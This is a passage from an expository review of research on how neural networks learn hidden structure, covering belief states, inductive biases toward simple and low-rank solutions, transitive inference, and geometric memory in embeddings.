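In the harder experiment, the random choices were a row of 32 bits, and the calculation was four steps of rule 30, the cellular automaton whose output looked random to networks in the earlier experiment. The researchers hid between zero and five bits of the starting row from the network. With h bits hidden, its loss on the final row fell to h bits, the lowest possible because the hidden bits are random. To reach that loss, a network has to work out the hidden bits from the first cells of the final row, then use them to predict the remaining cells. The compute needed for training grew exponentially with h, as one would expect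 if the network were testing all 2^h possibilities and discarding those that did not fit. The estimated epiplexity also grew with h.

The easier experiment used Markov chains over eight symbols. Each chain is defined by a table with one row per symbol, which gives the probabilities of what comes after that symbol. For every example, the generator drew a new random table, printed it with some rows missing, and then printed a sequence sampled from the full table. The network can look up the probabilities for a symbol whose row is visible, but if the row is missing, it has to estimate them from what followed that symbol earlier in the sequence.

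The networks ended up using both methods, since their final loss matched the best possible result of combining them. They first learned to look up the visible rows, and guessed the missing ones more crudely from how common each symbol was. They later learned to track which symbols followed which. The program that generated the data never estimates a probability, so it didn't contain this method. Hiding more rows doesn't always give the network more to learn. Epiplexity was higher when some rows were missing than when all or none were, because the network needed both methods only when some were missing.

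The same need arises for models that don't predict one token at a time. To calculate how probable a piece of data is, a model has to account for every set of hidden choices that could have produced it, whereas generating the data takes only one set. Finzi and colleagues give the example of variational autoencoders, networks in which a decoder turns hidden variables into data and an encoder works backwards from data to the hidden variables. Training requires the encoder, but generating new data afterwards does not.

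Even so, this task has a short, practical solution, as did the earlier experiment with cellular automata. With five hidden bits there are only 32 possible starting rows, and running rule 30 on all of them takes 32 × 4 × 32 = 4,096 cell updates. Code to count the transitions in a Markov chain would also take only a few lines. The experiments show that transformers learn methods of inference that the generator lacks, but not that the shortest practical predictor has to be much longer than the generator.

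### More computation, less structure

Rule 54 shows more directly how structure can substitute for computation. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict a row of cells 64 steps ahead. Some predicted that row directly, while others wrote out every fourth row until they reached it, 16 rows in all. The researchers added the epiplexity to the number of bits needed to record the data, then compared the totals for the two approaches.

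The direct approach was better at small compute budgets, and its epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel across the row and collide, and the researchers think the networks were learning more of these patterns and the results of their collisions. This would let a network skip most of the simulation. But above a certain budget, the networks that wrote out 16 rows suddenly became better, and both the total and the epiplexity dropped sharply. They had probably learned the rule itself, which is very short, and were applying it repeatedly. Writing out only two, four or eight rows gave no advantage, perhaps because each prediction still covered too many steps.

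The sudden drop is good evidence that the networks with less compute had learned a long program because they could not run the short one. The claim about travelling patterns is less certain, because it rests on losses and description lengths rather than the networks' activations. The researchers also expect rule 54 to be unusual. With natural data, networks are unlikely to reach a short rule, so more computation should normally reveal more structure.

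They use this idea to define emergence. Suppose two observers predict the same system, and one has much less computing time than the other. The system is emergent if both observers need programs of about the same length to predict one step ahead, but the observer with less time needs a longer program to predict many steps ahead, and this difference in length keeps growing as the system gets larger. They suspect that Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton, meets this definition, but have not proved it.

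### How attention builds a belief

The formula for updating beliefs works one token at a time, with each belief computed from the one before. A transformer layer handles all positions at once, so it can't do this. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what one-layer transformers do instead when they learn Mess3. Their attention module adds up a separate correction for every token so far:

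π + Σ [Pr(S | z) − π].

Here π is the belief before any tokens, S is the current hidden state, and the sum runs over the tokens z. Each correction uses Pr(S | z), which is what an observer would believe now if they had seen only the token z at its position.

Adding a separate correction for each symbol can give an impossible belief, as in the Zero-One-Random process. After a 1 and then a 0, the corrections for S0, S1 and SR are (1/3, 0, −1/3) for the 1 and (0, 1/3, −1/3) for the 0. Adding them to the starting belief gives (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), which sums to 1 but contains a negative probability. The correct belief is (1/2, 1/2, 0), so a later part of the network has to fix this. In the Mess3 transformers, the activations after attention formed a fractal that differed in shape from the correct one, and the next module stretched and squeezed it to match.

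The theory also predicts how much the network should attend to each earlier token. In the version of Mess3 tested, a token's influence should shrink by a factor of 1 − 3x with each step back, where x is the probability of moving from one state to a particular other state. With x = 0.15 the factor is 0.55, and the trained network's attention weights closely followed this decay.

If x is greater than 1/3, the factor is negative, so the corrections should alternate between positive and negative. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single attention head can't produce this pattern. Transformers with one head did predict these processes worse and captured the beliefs only partly. Transformers with two heads didn't have this problem, because one head supplied the positive corrections and the other supplied the negative ones. Piotrowski and colleagues had predicted both the failure and the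 fix, which is more convincing than a good fit alone. Their analysis covers only one layer and one family of processes, and it matched the transformers less closely when single tokens revealed more about the hidden state.

### Why train a feature that doesn't help with the next token?

Some networks read one token at a time and keep only a running summary. To predict as well as possible, such a network has to put its full belief into the summary, because it can't recover anything the summary leaves out. A transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens, so it could in principle work out each distinction only when a prediction depends on it. It is therefore less obvious why training would make a transformer compute features that don't help predict the next token.

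Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, looked for the answer in the gradient, which tells the training procedure how a small change in each weight would affect the penalty. For a feature at a given position, they split the gradient into three parts:

- Direct learning comes from the penalty for the very next token.
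- Pre-caching comes from penalties at later positions, where attention picks up what the network computed earlier.
- Circuit sharing comes from everything else. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if a feature is useful in one place, the network tends to compute it in other places too.

They tested the split by blocking parts of it. In one task, the first half of each sequence was random, and the second half consisted of whichever tokens had most often followed the token A. To solve it, a network has to mark each token that follows an A, long before any prediction depends on those tokens. Transformers trained without pre-caching could not learn the task.

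The researchers also studied a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. Probes can read the positions of the pieces from such a network, although it is trained only on moves. Shai and colleagues had suggested that the board acts as a belief state in such games, because it determines which moves can legally follow. But not every square affects which moves are legal next. For squares that had no effect, direct learning made no clear contribution (a 95% interval of −4.69 to 2.74 on the researchers' scale of influence), while pre-caching (0.55 to 3.05) and circuit sharing (2.93 to 9.91) both contributed. The total influence was lower than for squares that did have an effect, and probes read these squares less accurately, which helps to explain why the network represents the board unevenly.

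The results for language were more mixed. Small transformers trained on children's stories had a much higher loss without pre-caching (3.29, compared with 2.53). But probes for parts of speech and other simple grammar worked about equally well either way, so pre-caching must have helped with something else.

Retraining a large model in this way would take too much compute. For Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google, Rofin and colleagues instead estimated the balance by removing features one at a time and comparing the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. If a model stores features in order to plan ahead, the features with the most influence on later predictions should be the most useful for guessing later tokens, but the correlation was negative. Activations that reveal later tokens are therefore not evidence of planning by themselves, since a feature that helps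 with the next token often happens to help with later ones too.

### From toy processes to language

Most of these experiments use tiny processes, and it isn't clear that their results apply to language. One difficulty is that a belief about all the possible causes of an English text would need far more numbers than any residual stream contains, so a language model could store it only in some compressed form.

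A network can compress its beliefs by keeping separate ones about separate things. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on five hidden processes that ran side by side, with a single token standing for each combination of their outputs. One belief about all five processes would take 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs would take 10. The trained network needed 11 dimensions to capture 95% of the variation in its activations, whereas a joint belief was predicted to need 135. The network stayed close to the compact form even when the researchers replaced 20% of the tokens with random ones, although separate beliefs then lose some useful information. However, each belief in these processes corresponds exactly to a prediction about the next token, so the experiment can't show whether networks encode structure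 beyond that prediction.

Much the same is true of a test in an ordinary pretrained model. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, long lists of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions matched the distribution, and its activations lay along smooth curves corresponding to the mean and the spread. When the mean suddenly changed from 300 to 700, the model's predicted mean moved quickly, but its predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. An observer unsure of what had changed might behave this way. But the model's predictions for the next number already show both the mean and the spread, so the activations need not contain anything more than that.

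Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used data closer to natural language by hiding a known process in ordinary prose. While Gemma 2 2B wrote 400,000 short documents, he nudged its activations in one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction usually stayed the same for about 20 tokens and then changed to one of its two neighbours on a ring. He then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on these documents alone. A linear probe on the new model's activations identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. An ideal observer with access to Gemma's probabilities reached 76.2%.

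Most of this success came from recognising the current direction from the wording, rather than from learning the ring. Jerpelea trained a second model on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, so there was no ring to learn. On the original documents, its activations still predicted the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.41, compared with 0.49 for the first model. Knowing which direction tends to come next therefore added only about 0.08.

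The first model's activations did contain a trace of the ring. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each of the eight directions, using only text from before the first change so that traces of a neighbouring direction could not create a false ring. The two main axes of variation showed no ring. But a search for a circle elsewhere in the activations found one that accounted for 38% of the variation between the averages, and the true order fitted it better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. In the model trained on random jumps, the true order fitted no better than most. Jerpelea did not test whether altering the activations changed the predictions, so the model may not use the ring.

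## What does the learner add when the data leave the answer open?

Training can force a network to learn a procedure, but only if the training penalty would be higher without it. On questions outside the training data, the penalty does not determine the answer, so the answer depends on the learner's inductive bias. This bias comes from the network's architecture, its random starting weights, and gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight a little in whatever direction lowers the penalty.

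### Counting the functions that fit

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied networks that read seven bits and output one, a case small enough to count every possible function. Seven bits can form 128 combinations, and a function assigns a zero or one to each, so there are 2^128 possible functions. The researchers chose one function as the target, trained networks on 64 of the combinations and tested them on the other 64.

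That leaves 2^64 functions, about 18 billion billion, that fit the training data perfectly. For any unseen combination, exactly half output 0 and half output 1. A learner that picks one of these functions at random therefore has a 50% chance of being right about that combination, however regular the training examples look.

According to the "no free lunch" theorems, all learners do equally well on unseen inputs when we average over every possible target function. So a learner that beats chance on some targets must do worse than chance on others.

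### A preference for simple functions

Neural networks are biased toward simple functions even before training. Mingard and colleagues drew 100 million sets of random weights for a ten-layer network and recorded which function each set produced. They measured a function's complexity by how far a standard compression method could shorten the list of its 128 output bits, so a list that repeats a short pattern has low complexity. The frequency of a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity increased.

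Each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of functions, so a drop in the probability of each function matters only if it is steep. In a network with ordinary settings, that probability fell about as fast as the number of functions rose, so random weights were about as likely to produce a simple function as a complex one.

The researchers then weakened this preference by drawing the initial weights from a distribution eight times as wide. Even then, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but this was not enough to offset the huge number of complex ones. Both kinds of network learned the 64 training examples perfectly. The networks with the weaker preference made many more mistakes on the other 64 when the target was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex.

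A wider spread of initial weights could affect training in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the preference for simplicity. Mingard and colleagues provide better evidence with a calculation. They multiplied the probability that random weights would produce a function at each level of complexity by the chance that the best functions at that level would fit the training data. The result captured the main trends in what trained networks learned, for both spreads and for different amounts of data. The calculation does not involve gradient descent, so here the preference seems to come mostly from the architecture and the initial weights.

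Networks that classified handwritten digits and small photographs also did worse with a wider spread, but they were too large for the same calculation. The researchers expect gradient descent to add its own biases, which may matter more in large language models.

### Filling in a two-by-two table

We can't directly predict how a network will answer a particular question from its general preference for simplicity. In a small example, Anna lives in Paris and speaks French, and Bruno also lives in Paris.

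| | Lives in Paris | Speaks French |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 1 |
| Bruno | 1 | ? |

Any number x in the empty cell fits the data. Suppose the learner picks the x that makes the whole table smallest. There are several ways to measure the size of a table, and they give different values of x for Bruno.

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Here it is √(3 + x²), which is smallest when x = 0. A learner that minimises this norm will therefore set x = 0 and not predict that Bruno speaks French.

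The nuclear norm of a table is the sum of its singular values. A table, treated as a matrix, turns one vector into another, and its singular values are the factors by which it stretches vectors along its main perpendicular directions. The table's rank is the number of its singular values that aren't zero. In a table of rank 1, every row is a multiple of the same row.

A two-by-two table has two singular values, σ₁ and σ₂. Their squares add up to the square of the Frobenius norm, and their product is the absolute value of the determinant, which here is |x − 1|. So

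(σ₁ + σ₂)² = σ₁² + σ₂² + 2σ₁σ₂ = 3 + x² + 2|x − 1|.

The nuclear norm is √5, or about 2.24, when x = 0, and reaches its minimum of 2 when x = 1. A learner that minimises the nuclear norm therefore sets x = 1, which predicts that Bruno speaks French.

The layout of a network's weights can determine which norm it minimises. Suppose a network stores the table as four separate weights that start near zero. No training example involves Bruno's French, so gradient descent leaves that weight at its starting value near zero.

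Now suppose the network keeps a number for each person and each column, and gets each cell by multiplying its person's number by its column's number. If all four numbers are 1, the three known cells are correct. Bruno's number had to fit the fact that he lives in Paris, and the number for French had to fit the fact that Anna speaks it. Their product fills the empty cell with a 1, although no training example included that cell.

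With several numbers for each person and column, the network could also put a 0 in the empty cell, but it would need larger numbers. Half the sum of the squares of these numbers is at least 2 for a table of four 1s, and at least 2.24 if the empty cell is filled with a 0. This minimum equals the table's nuclear norm, so keeping the numbers small keeps the nuclear norm small.

But gradient descent doesn't always minimise the nuclear norm. In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, Razin and Cohen (2020) analysed a two-by-two table with 1s in two opposite corners, a 0 in a third and nothing in the fourth. The nuclear and Frobenius norms are both smallest with a 0 in the empty cell. But Razin and Cohen prove that when a network representing the table as a product of matrices is trained to fit the three known cells, at least half the time the empty cell is pushed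 towards infinity. Every norm then grows without limit, while the table approaches rank 1. They suggest that gradient descent favours low rank, and that a low norm is often a side effect. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) also reports a stronger pull towards low rank than minimising the nuclear norm would produce.

In the Paris table, low rank and low nuclear norm both give 1 for Bruno, so the answer is the same whichever description is right. But it depends on the facts being connected through Anna, who shares a home with Bruno and speaks French. If Anna's home were missing too, putting the same number in both gaps would give the same nuclear norm for any number between 0 and 1, so the norm would not determine the answer. *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion* (2024) confirms in experiments that such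 connections strongly influence which solution gradient descent finds.

### One attention layer, written two ways

The finetuned language models that concluded that Raul speaks French or codes in Java were in much the same position as a network filling in the row for Bruno. To explain their behaviour, Huang and colleagues trained a transformer with a single attention layer. In this layer, the value matrix converts each token's representation into information to pass on, and the output matrix converts that information into what the layer adds at the receiving position. Because one matrix acts directly after the other, theorists often replace them with their product, which can compute exactly the same functions if the two matrices are large enough.

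The researchers invented 80 people in 20 groups of four, with one home and one language per group. The training data included everyone's home but the language of only one person per group. Both versions of the layer learned the training data perfectly. With separate matrices, the layer also gave the right language for the other 60 people. With the merged matrix, it did not generalise at all, and its weights linking those people to the languages were zero.

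Huang and colleagues trace the difference to the two norms. They prove that training pushes separate matrices towards a small nuclear norm and the merged matrix towards a small Frobenius norm, as long as every correct training answer beats the alternatives by a fixed margin. Suppose each group has m people whose language is in the training data and n people whose language isn't. With separate matrices, the correct language for a person in the second category then wins by at least

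min(√(m/n), 1).

In the experiment, m is 1 and n is 3, so the margin is at least 0.58, compared with zero for the merged matrix. One example per group is enough to make the margin positive, which fits the finding that language models learned such links from as few as four people per group.

The theorem describes a simplified form of attention and treats the attention weights as fixed. For separate matrices, it shows only that training heads towards a point that meets the usual conditions for a minimum but might not be the minimum.

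A single layer is too shallow to chain two facts together, so it does not reason that Raul lives in Paris and that people in Paris speak French. The shared factors link Raul to French directly. (Whether large language models can join two facts that they learned separately is a different matter.)

### The same mechanism produces false inferences

The calculation for Bruno does not depend on what the columns mean. If the second column were "codes in Java", the numbers and the conclusion would be the same. The margin in the theorem likewise depends only on how many people are in each category, so an accidental link has the same effect as a real one.

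The finetuned language models mostly behaved this way. Huang and colleagues tested five models, each on one real link and four made-up ones. A model that had learned only the type of answer required, such as a language, would rank the expected answer 2 on average, where 0 is the top rank. For the real link, the averages were between 0.00 and 0.13. For the made-up links, 17 of the 20 averages were below 2, so the models had usually learned something from the accidental pairing.

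Two of the three exceptions involved cities paired with the wrong languages. For these, Qwen-2-7B averaged 4.55, about what random guessing among all ten candidates would give. The model had presumably already learned which languages people speak in those cities. The theory starts from a blank network, so it leaves out such prior knowledge. Huang and colleagues didn't merge the matrices of the large models, so they haven't proven that the nuclear norm explains those models' mistakes.

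### How a network learns that A outranks C

Psychologists use a task called transitive inference to study reasoning in people and animals. The learner is taught that A ranks above B and B above C, and then has to compare A with C. If the letters stand for people's heights, A must rank above C. If they stand for sports teams, that is only a good guess, and in rock-paper-scissors it is wrong. The learner can't tell from the training pairs alone which kind of relation they come from.

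*A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference* (Lippl, Kay and colleagues, 2024) explains why many learners assume a ranking anyway. In the simplest case, the network represents the two items separately and adds up their contributions, so its output is a difference between two ranks, r_A − r_B. If it learns to output 1 for A over B and for B over C, the ranks of A, B and C could be 1, 0 and −1. Its output for A over C is then 2. Such a network cannot represent a relation that isn't transitive. Its output is also larger for items farther apart in the ranking, which would explain why people and animals tend to do better on those pairs.

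Most networks can also respond to a specific pair of items. Lippl and colleagues describe this with a single number α, the conjunctivity factor. It is 0 if the network represents the items entirely separately and 1 if it represents each pair as an indivisible unit. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, give the resulting formula. For a pair of items j and k that was not in the training data, the output is r_j − r_k. For a training pair with the correct answer y (1 or −1), it is

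m·y + (1 − m)(r_j − r_k), where m = α/(α + 1/c).

A weaker penalty on large weights during training makes c larger. The term m·y works like a lookup table and affects only the training pairs, so the ranks alone determine the network's answer to every new comparison. The network gets standard transitive inference right for any α below 1, but at α = 1 it has only the lookup table and cannot generalise. A typical network with one hidden layer has an α of about 0.15.

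As with Bruno, the learner is biased toward small weights. An item's rank helps with every pair that includes it, so using ranks can require smaller weights than storing each answer separately. Other arrangements also work. *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task* (2024) describes networks that generalised perfectly but used several different internal solutions.

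The formula assumes that training changes only the network's last layer. Researchers call a network "lazy" if its internal features hardly change during training and "rich" if they change a lot. Rich training often improves generalisation, but Lippl and colleagues found that it made transitive inference worse. Keeping the hidden weights small led the rich networks to encode the items in a local way that did not support comparisons between distant ones.

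Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, found the opposite for sameness. They trained two-layer networks to judge whether two vectors were the same, then tested them on new vectors. Rich networks needed only a small set of training vectors, whatever the vectors' length. Lazy networks needed many more, and the number could grow as fast as the square of the length. Rich training, which helps a network recognise sameness, can therefore stop it from learning a ranking.

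### Rankings in the weights and in the prompt

A network's earlier learning can also serve as an inductive bias. When Geerts and colleagues supplied rankings in the prompt, their transformers only copied answers and did not order distant pairs. The researchers traced this copying to attention heads in the network's two layers. First-layer heads attach each answer to the pair before it, and second-layer heads find the pair that matches the question and copy its answer.

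They then trained the same kind of network on a task without any rankings. Each prompt contained 12 examples of a new linear rule, and the network had to apply that rule to another input. After 50,000 training steps, they gave it the neighbouring pairs of a ranking in the prompt, with no further training. This network did order distant pairs, did better the farther apart the two images were in the ranking, and showed no sign of the copying heads. Learning linear rules had probably left it with a tendency to assign each image a number, which is all that transitive inference requires.

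Wording can have a similar effect in pretrained language models. Geerts and colleagues prompted seven models with rankings and told them to imagine the items on either a number line or a circle. All but the smallest model did better with the number line, and the difference was largest when the ranking contradicted real-world knowledge. But the instruction to arrange items on a circle "from smallest to largest" is confusing, so part of the difference may come from the circle instruction making performance worse.

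Transformers can also learn to work through a ranking in the prompt one step at a time. In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to do this on many different rankings, then finetuned them on a single ranking of seven items. On the ranking they had learned in finetuning, the networks were more accurate when the two items were further apart. On new rankings in the prompt, they were less accurate when the items were further apart, because those pairs took more steps. The researchers found the same reversal in 40 human participants and in 15 of 18 language models.

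In another experiment, researchers took a ranking that had appeared very often in training and reversed it in the prompt. The stored ranking had been useful, but it now conflicted with the prompt. When the network had to answer immediately, its answers about items that were not adjacent in the ranking agreed with the prompt less often than random guesses would. It had to write out steps to overcome the familiar order, and it needed more steps for items further apart.

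### When the ranking has an exception

A preference for rankings can also cause errors when only one fact breaks the pattern. Cheng and Lippl studied nine items in order, which we can think of as sports teams. The training data contain every neighbouring pair and one exception, in which team 6 beats team 4. Teams 4, 5 and 6 then form a loop, in which each beats one of the others. Ideally, a model would memorise the loop and still infer that team 3 beats team 7.

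Whether the model does depends on how much it relies on ranks and how much on memorised corrections. If it keeps the ranks as close to zero as it can, teams 1 to 4 get 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, team 5 gets 0, and teams 6 to 9 get 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. These ranks correctly order every step outside the loop, and memorised corrections can fix the loop. But they also put team 7 (0.5) above team 3 (−0.5), so the model infers that team 7 would beat team 3.

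If the model instead keeps the corrections as small as possible, teams 4, 5 and 6 all get a rank of 0. Team 3 then gets 1 and team 7 gets −1, which is the desired order. The models in the theory fall between these extremes. A larger α or a stronger penalty on large weights moves them towards the wrong answer. The penalty's effect is surprising, because such penalties usually improve generalisation.

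Finetuned language models made similar mistakes. Cheng and Lippl taught versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen3.5 relations between sports teams and between poker hands. The models generalised well when the relations included no exception. With an exception, they still did better than chance on pairs from the same side of the loop, but their results for pairs on opposite sides varied widely, and some were well below 50%. When they retrained only the last layer of Qwen3.5-4B and increased the penalty on changing that layer's weights, the model's answers about teams 3 and 7 became consistently wrong, as the theory had predicted.

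The training data don't strictly establish that team 3 should beat team 7 either. Cheng and Lippl defend that expectation by pointing to poker. Comparing starting hands in Texas Hold'em by which is more likely to win produces loops, but they found that inferring a winner across a loop would usually be correct. A network with this bias would therefore do well on poker hands, but equally badly on a game whose loops ran the other way.

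An explanation based on inductive bias can predict what a network will guess, and sometimes why, but predicting whether the guess is true requires separate facts about the world. Mingard and colleagues suggest that networks succeed at so many scientific problems because nature also favours simple patterns. They may be right, but the successes are a biased sample because people are more likely to report and use networks where they work. Inductive bias may also shape how a network arranges what it has stored. One proposal is that embeddings have a spectral bias, a preference for the broadest patterns of connection in the data.

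## Can embeddings store consequences that the network was never told?

If a network's embeddings line up in the order of the six towns, the network has stored the distance between C and F, even though that distance was not in its training data. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that networks tend to develop this kind of geometric memory even when a plain table of facts would fit the training data equally well. They also argue that the reason is unclear.

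### A table or a map

Write Φ(u) for the embedding of town u, and f(u)[v] for the score a network gives town v when it has to name a neighbour of u. In associative memory,

f(u)[v] = Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v).

The embeddings here are only labels. They are random and nearly perpendicular, so the dot product of any two is close to zero. The facts are in a separate weight matrix W, which is a sum with one term for each fact. Each term turns one town's label into its neighbour's. Given C, the network produces high scores for B and D and scores near zero for everything else. Only the listed facts can be read from these scores, so A and F get the same score although A is closer to C.

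In geometric memory there is no W:

f(u)[v] = Φ(u)·Φ(v).

Neighbours now need similar embeddings to get a high score. If B's embedding resembles both A's and C's, then A's and C's will tend to resemble each other, although no training example links them. The scores can then reflect how many stops apart two towns are, even for pairs that never appeared together.

A network with several layers can mix these two extremes. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also count a network as geometric if its scores reveal only neighbours but a probe could recover the wider layout from its embeddings.

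### How neighbours determine the whole line

Suppose we give each town a number so that neighbours' numbers are as close as possible, measured by the sum of their squared differences. Giving every town the same number would be a useless solution, so we also require the numbers to add up to zero and their squares to have a fixed total. The best solution is proportional to

| A | B | C | D | E | F |
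|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.26 | −0.26 | −0.71 | −0.97 |

The calculation uses only the five neighbouring pairs, but it puts all six towns in order.

These numbers form an eigenvector of the line's Laplacian, a matrix with each town's number of neighbours on the diagonal, −1 for each neighbouring pair and 0 elsewhere. An eigenvector is a nonzero list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. The eigenvalue here is 0.27, the second smallest after 0, which belongs to the list whose numbers are all equal.

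The order is exact, but the distances are distorted. A and B are 0.26 apart and C and D are 0.52 apart, although each pair is separated by one stop. Still, any pair of towns separated by more stops is farther apart on this scale than any pair separated by fewer.

One number per town isn't enough to answer the training questions with dot products, because C and D are neighbours but their product is negative. If we add the next eigenvector (0.87, 0, −0.87, −0.87, 0, 0.87) as a second coordinate, each town scores higher with its neighbours than with any other town. But A now scores higher with F (−0.18) than with C (−0.50), although F is much farther away. The first coordinate still puts the towns in the right order, so a probe could find the layout even though the scores are misleading.

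These leading eigenvectors carry relations over many steps because their contributions shrink most slowly. Suppose a passenger moves to each neighbouring town with probability 1/4 at every step and otherwise stays put. The passenger's starting point affects where they are likely to be later, and we can split this effect into contributions from the eigenvectors of the Laplacian. Each step multiplies the contribution of the first non-constant eigenvector by 0.93, the next by 0.75 and the one after that by 0.5. After ten steps, 50% of the first contribution remains, 6% of the second and 0.1% of the third. Relations between distant towns therefore depend almost entirely on the first few eigenvectors, while the others mostly record local detail. Here, a network has a spectral bias if it favours these leading eigenvectors.

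### Two older models

The idea of storing many-step consequences is older than transformers. In 1993 Peter Dayan proposed the successor representation for learners that move between states:

M = (I − γP)⁻¹ = I + γP + γ²P² + …

P contains the probability of moving from each state to each other state in one step, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. Each entry of M is the expected number of future visits to a state, after this discounting. For the railway passenger and γ = 0.9, the row for C is:

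| A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.31 | 1.89 | 3.32 | 1.77 | 1.01 | 0.70 |

The passenger can't get from C to F in one step, so that entry of P is zero, but the same entry in M is 0.70. If the learner knows the reward in each town, multiplying M by the list of rewards gives the long-run value of starting in each town, without following any routes. The same M still works if the rewards change, but it becomes out of date if a track closes.

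M stores consequences, but Dayan's method trains the learner to predict visits many steps ahead, so it doesn't explain why a network trained only on single steps would store anything similar.

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2019), Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli analysed two-layer networks that learn the properties of items such as canaries, salmon, oaks and roses. They split the table of facts into paired patterns across items and properties (singular vectors), each pair with a strength (its singular value). The network learns stronger patterns first, and the time it takes to learn each one is roughly inversely proportional to its singular value. It separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish because the first distinction is the stronger pattern, although the data contain no labels for these groups.

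In this model, the network emphasizes broad patterns only temporarily. Noroozizadeh and colleagues point out that a network fully trained with the squared-error penalty Saxe and colleagues used reproduces the original table exactly. Broad patterns dominate only if training stops early or the network is too narrow to hold the rest.

### Finding the right arm of a star

Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested whether networks can use geometric memory on a path-star graph, which has a central root and many separate arms of equal length. Given the leaf at the end of an arm, the network must name the arm's first node, the one next to the root. A person with a list of the connections could find it by walking back from the leaf.

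Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan designed this graph in 2024 to make next-token predictors fail. In their version, each prompt described a new graph, and transformers did no better than chance even with two arms of five nodes. The new experiment instead used one huge graph, which the network had to store in its weights. It worked as follows:

1. The researchers trained the network on every connection in the graph, in both directions. Each example gave a node and asked for an adjacent one.
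2. They mixed in examples that gave a leaf and asked for the first node of its arm, but only for 75% of the arms. A few blank tokens before the answer gave the network extra computation.
3. They tested the network on the leaves of the remaining arms.

Transformers reached up to 100% accuracy on the unseen arms of graphs with up to 50,000 nodes and paths of 6 to 10 hops. Guessing among 10,000 arms would be right 0.01% of the time. Mamba, an architecture that keeps a running summary of the sequence instead of using attention, also succeeded.

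This task should be very hard to learn with a lookup table. The network would have to look up the node before the leaf, then the node before that, up to ten times. Getting nine lookups right doesn't help if the tenth is wrong, so the training loss would barely fall until the whole chain worked. The time needed to find the right chain should therefore grow exponentially with its length. Earlier experiments made such chains easier to learn, for example by using only two hops or by including shorter paths that the network could learn first. Here all paths had the same length, and the network got no training signal from the nodes in between.

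The embeddings suggest how the network avoided the chain. A leaf's embedding was more similar to that of the first node on its own arm than to those of the first nodes on other arms, including on unseen arms. The network could therefore compare the leaf with the root's neighbours and choose the most similar one.

When the researchers froze the embeddings at random values, the transformer failed to learn the task even after 50,000 passes through the data. This supports the idea that the transformer needs geometric memory, but they call the evidence preliminary. The existing proofs mostly show that some chains of lookups are hard to learn, which doesn't establish that this one is.

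The task also requires the network to encode only which arm each leaf is on, not a full map. It could do this by giving all nodes on an arm similar embeddings, without recording how far apart they are. Success over ten hops therefore doesn't show that the embeddings encode the number of hops.

### Four explanations that fall short

Noroozizadeh and colleagues considered four reasons why a network might prefer a map to a table, and rejected all of them.

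The similarity between the two ends of an arm also appeared in networks trained only on individual connections, so the questions about leaves may not be needed to make the network build a map. When the researchers then finetuned a transformer trained this way to name first nodes, it reached high accuracy on unseen arms, but that accuracy soon collapsed.

A lack of room for a table does not explain the maps, because the same networks could memorise every connection when their embeddings were frozen. The researchers tested this on small graphs, including a ring of 15 nodes and a four-by-four grid. Maps also formed in a network with 512 numbers per embedding, without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training).

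Gradient descent doesn't seem to find a map sooner than a table. A wide network with frozen embeddings stored a tiny star as a table in 2 steps, whereas a network with trainable embeddings took about 100 steps to form a map, and about 200 in some other runs. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the two-step result used a learning rate of 0.1, which was too high for maps to form. But a table is clearly easy to find, since a single gradient step can add up all the listed pairs. Networks typically memorise the connections first and rearrange their embeddings later.

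Maps and tables take similar amounts of storage for lines, rings and stars, which weakens the fourth explanation, that a map is a shorter description. A table needs an entry for each connection and a map needs an embedding for each node, and these graphs have almost equal numbers of both. On the railway, five table entries take about 13 bits if each names one of six towns, while six positions take about 15.5 bits. The total size of the weights isn't clearly smaller for a map either. For these graphs, the two kinds of storage differ by a factor of two at most.

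The nuclear-norm explanation for why models infer that Raul speaks French doesn't obviously apply here, because a complete list of connections leaves no empty cells to fill. The researchers say a subtler measure of simplicity might still explain the preference.

Weight decay does seem to matter in some tasks. Singh found that the networks trained on neighbouring comparisons never organised their embeddings without it. Singh also proves why it should help. If a network reads an item's rank along one direction, and neighbours must differ by a fixed margin, then the smallest possible embeddings lie on an evenly spaced line. In the trained network, the items at the ends were farther apart than the proof predicts. The Laplacian's eigenvector instead places towns closer together at the ends, so Singh's line probably has a different cause.

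### Where the spectral bias comes from

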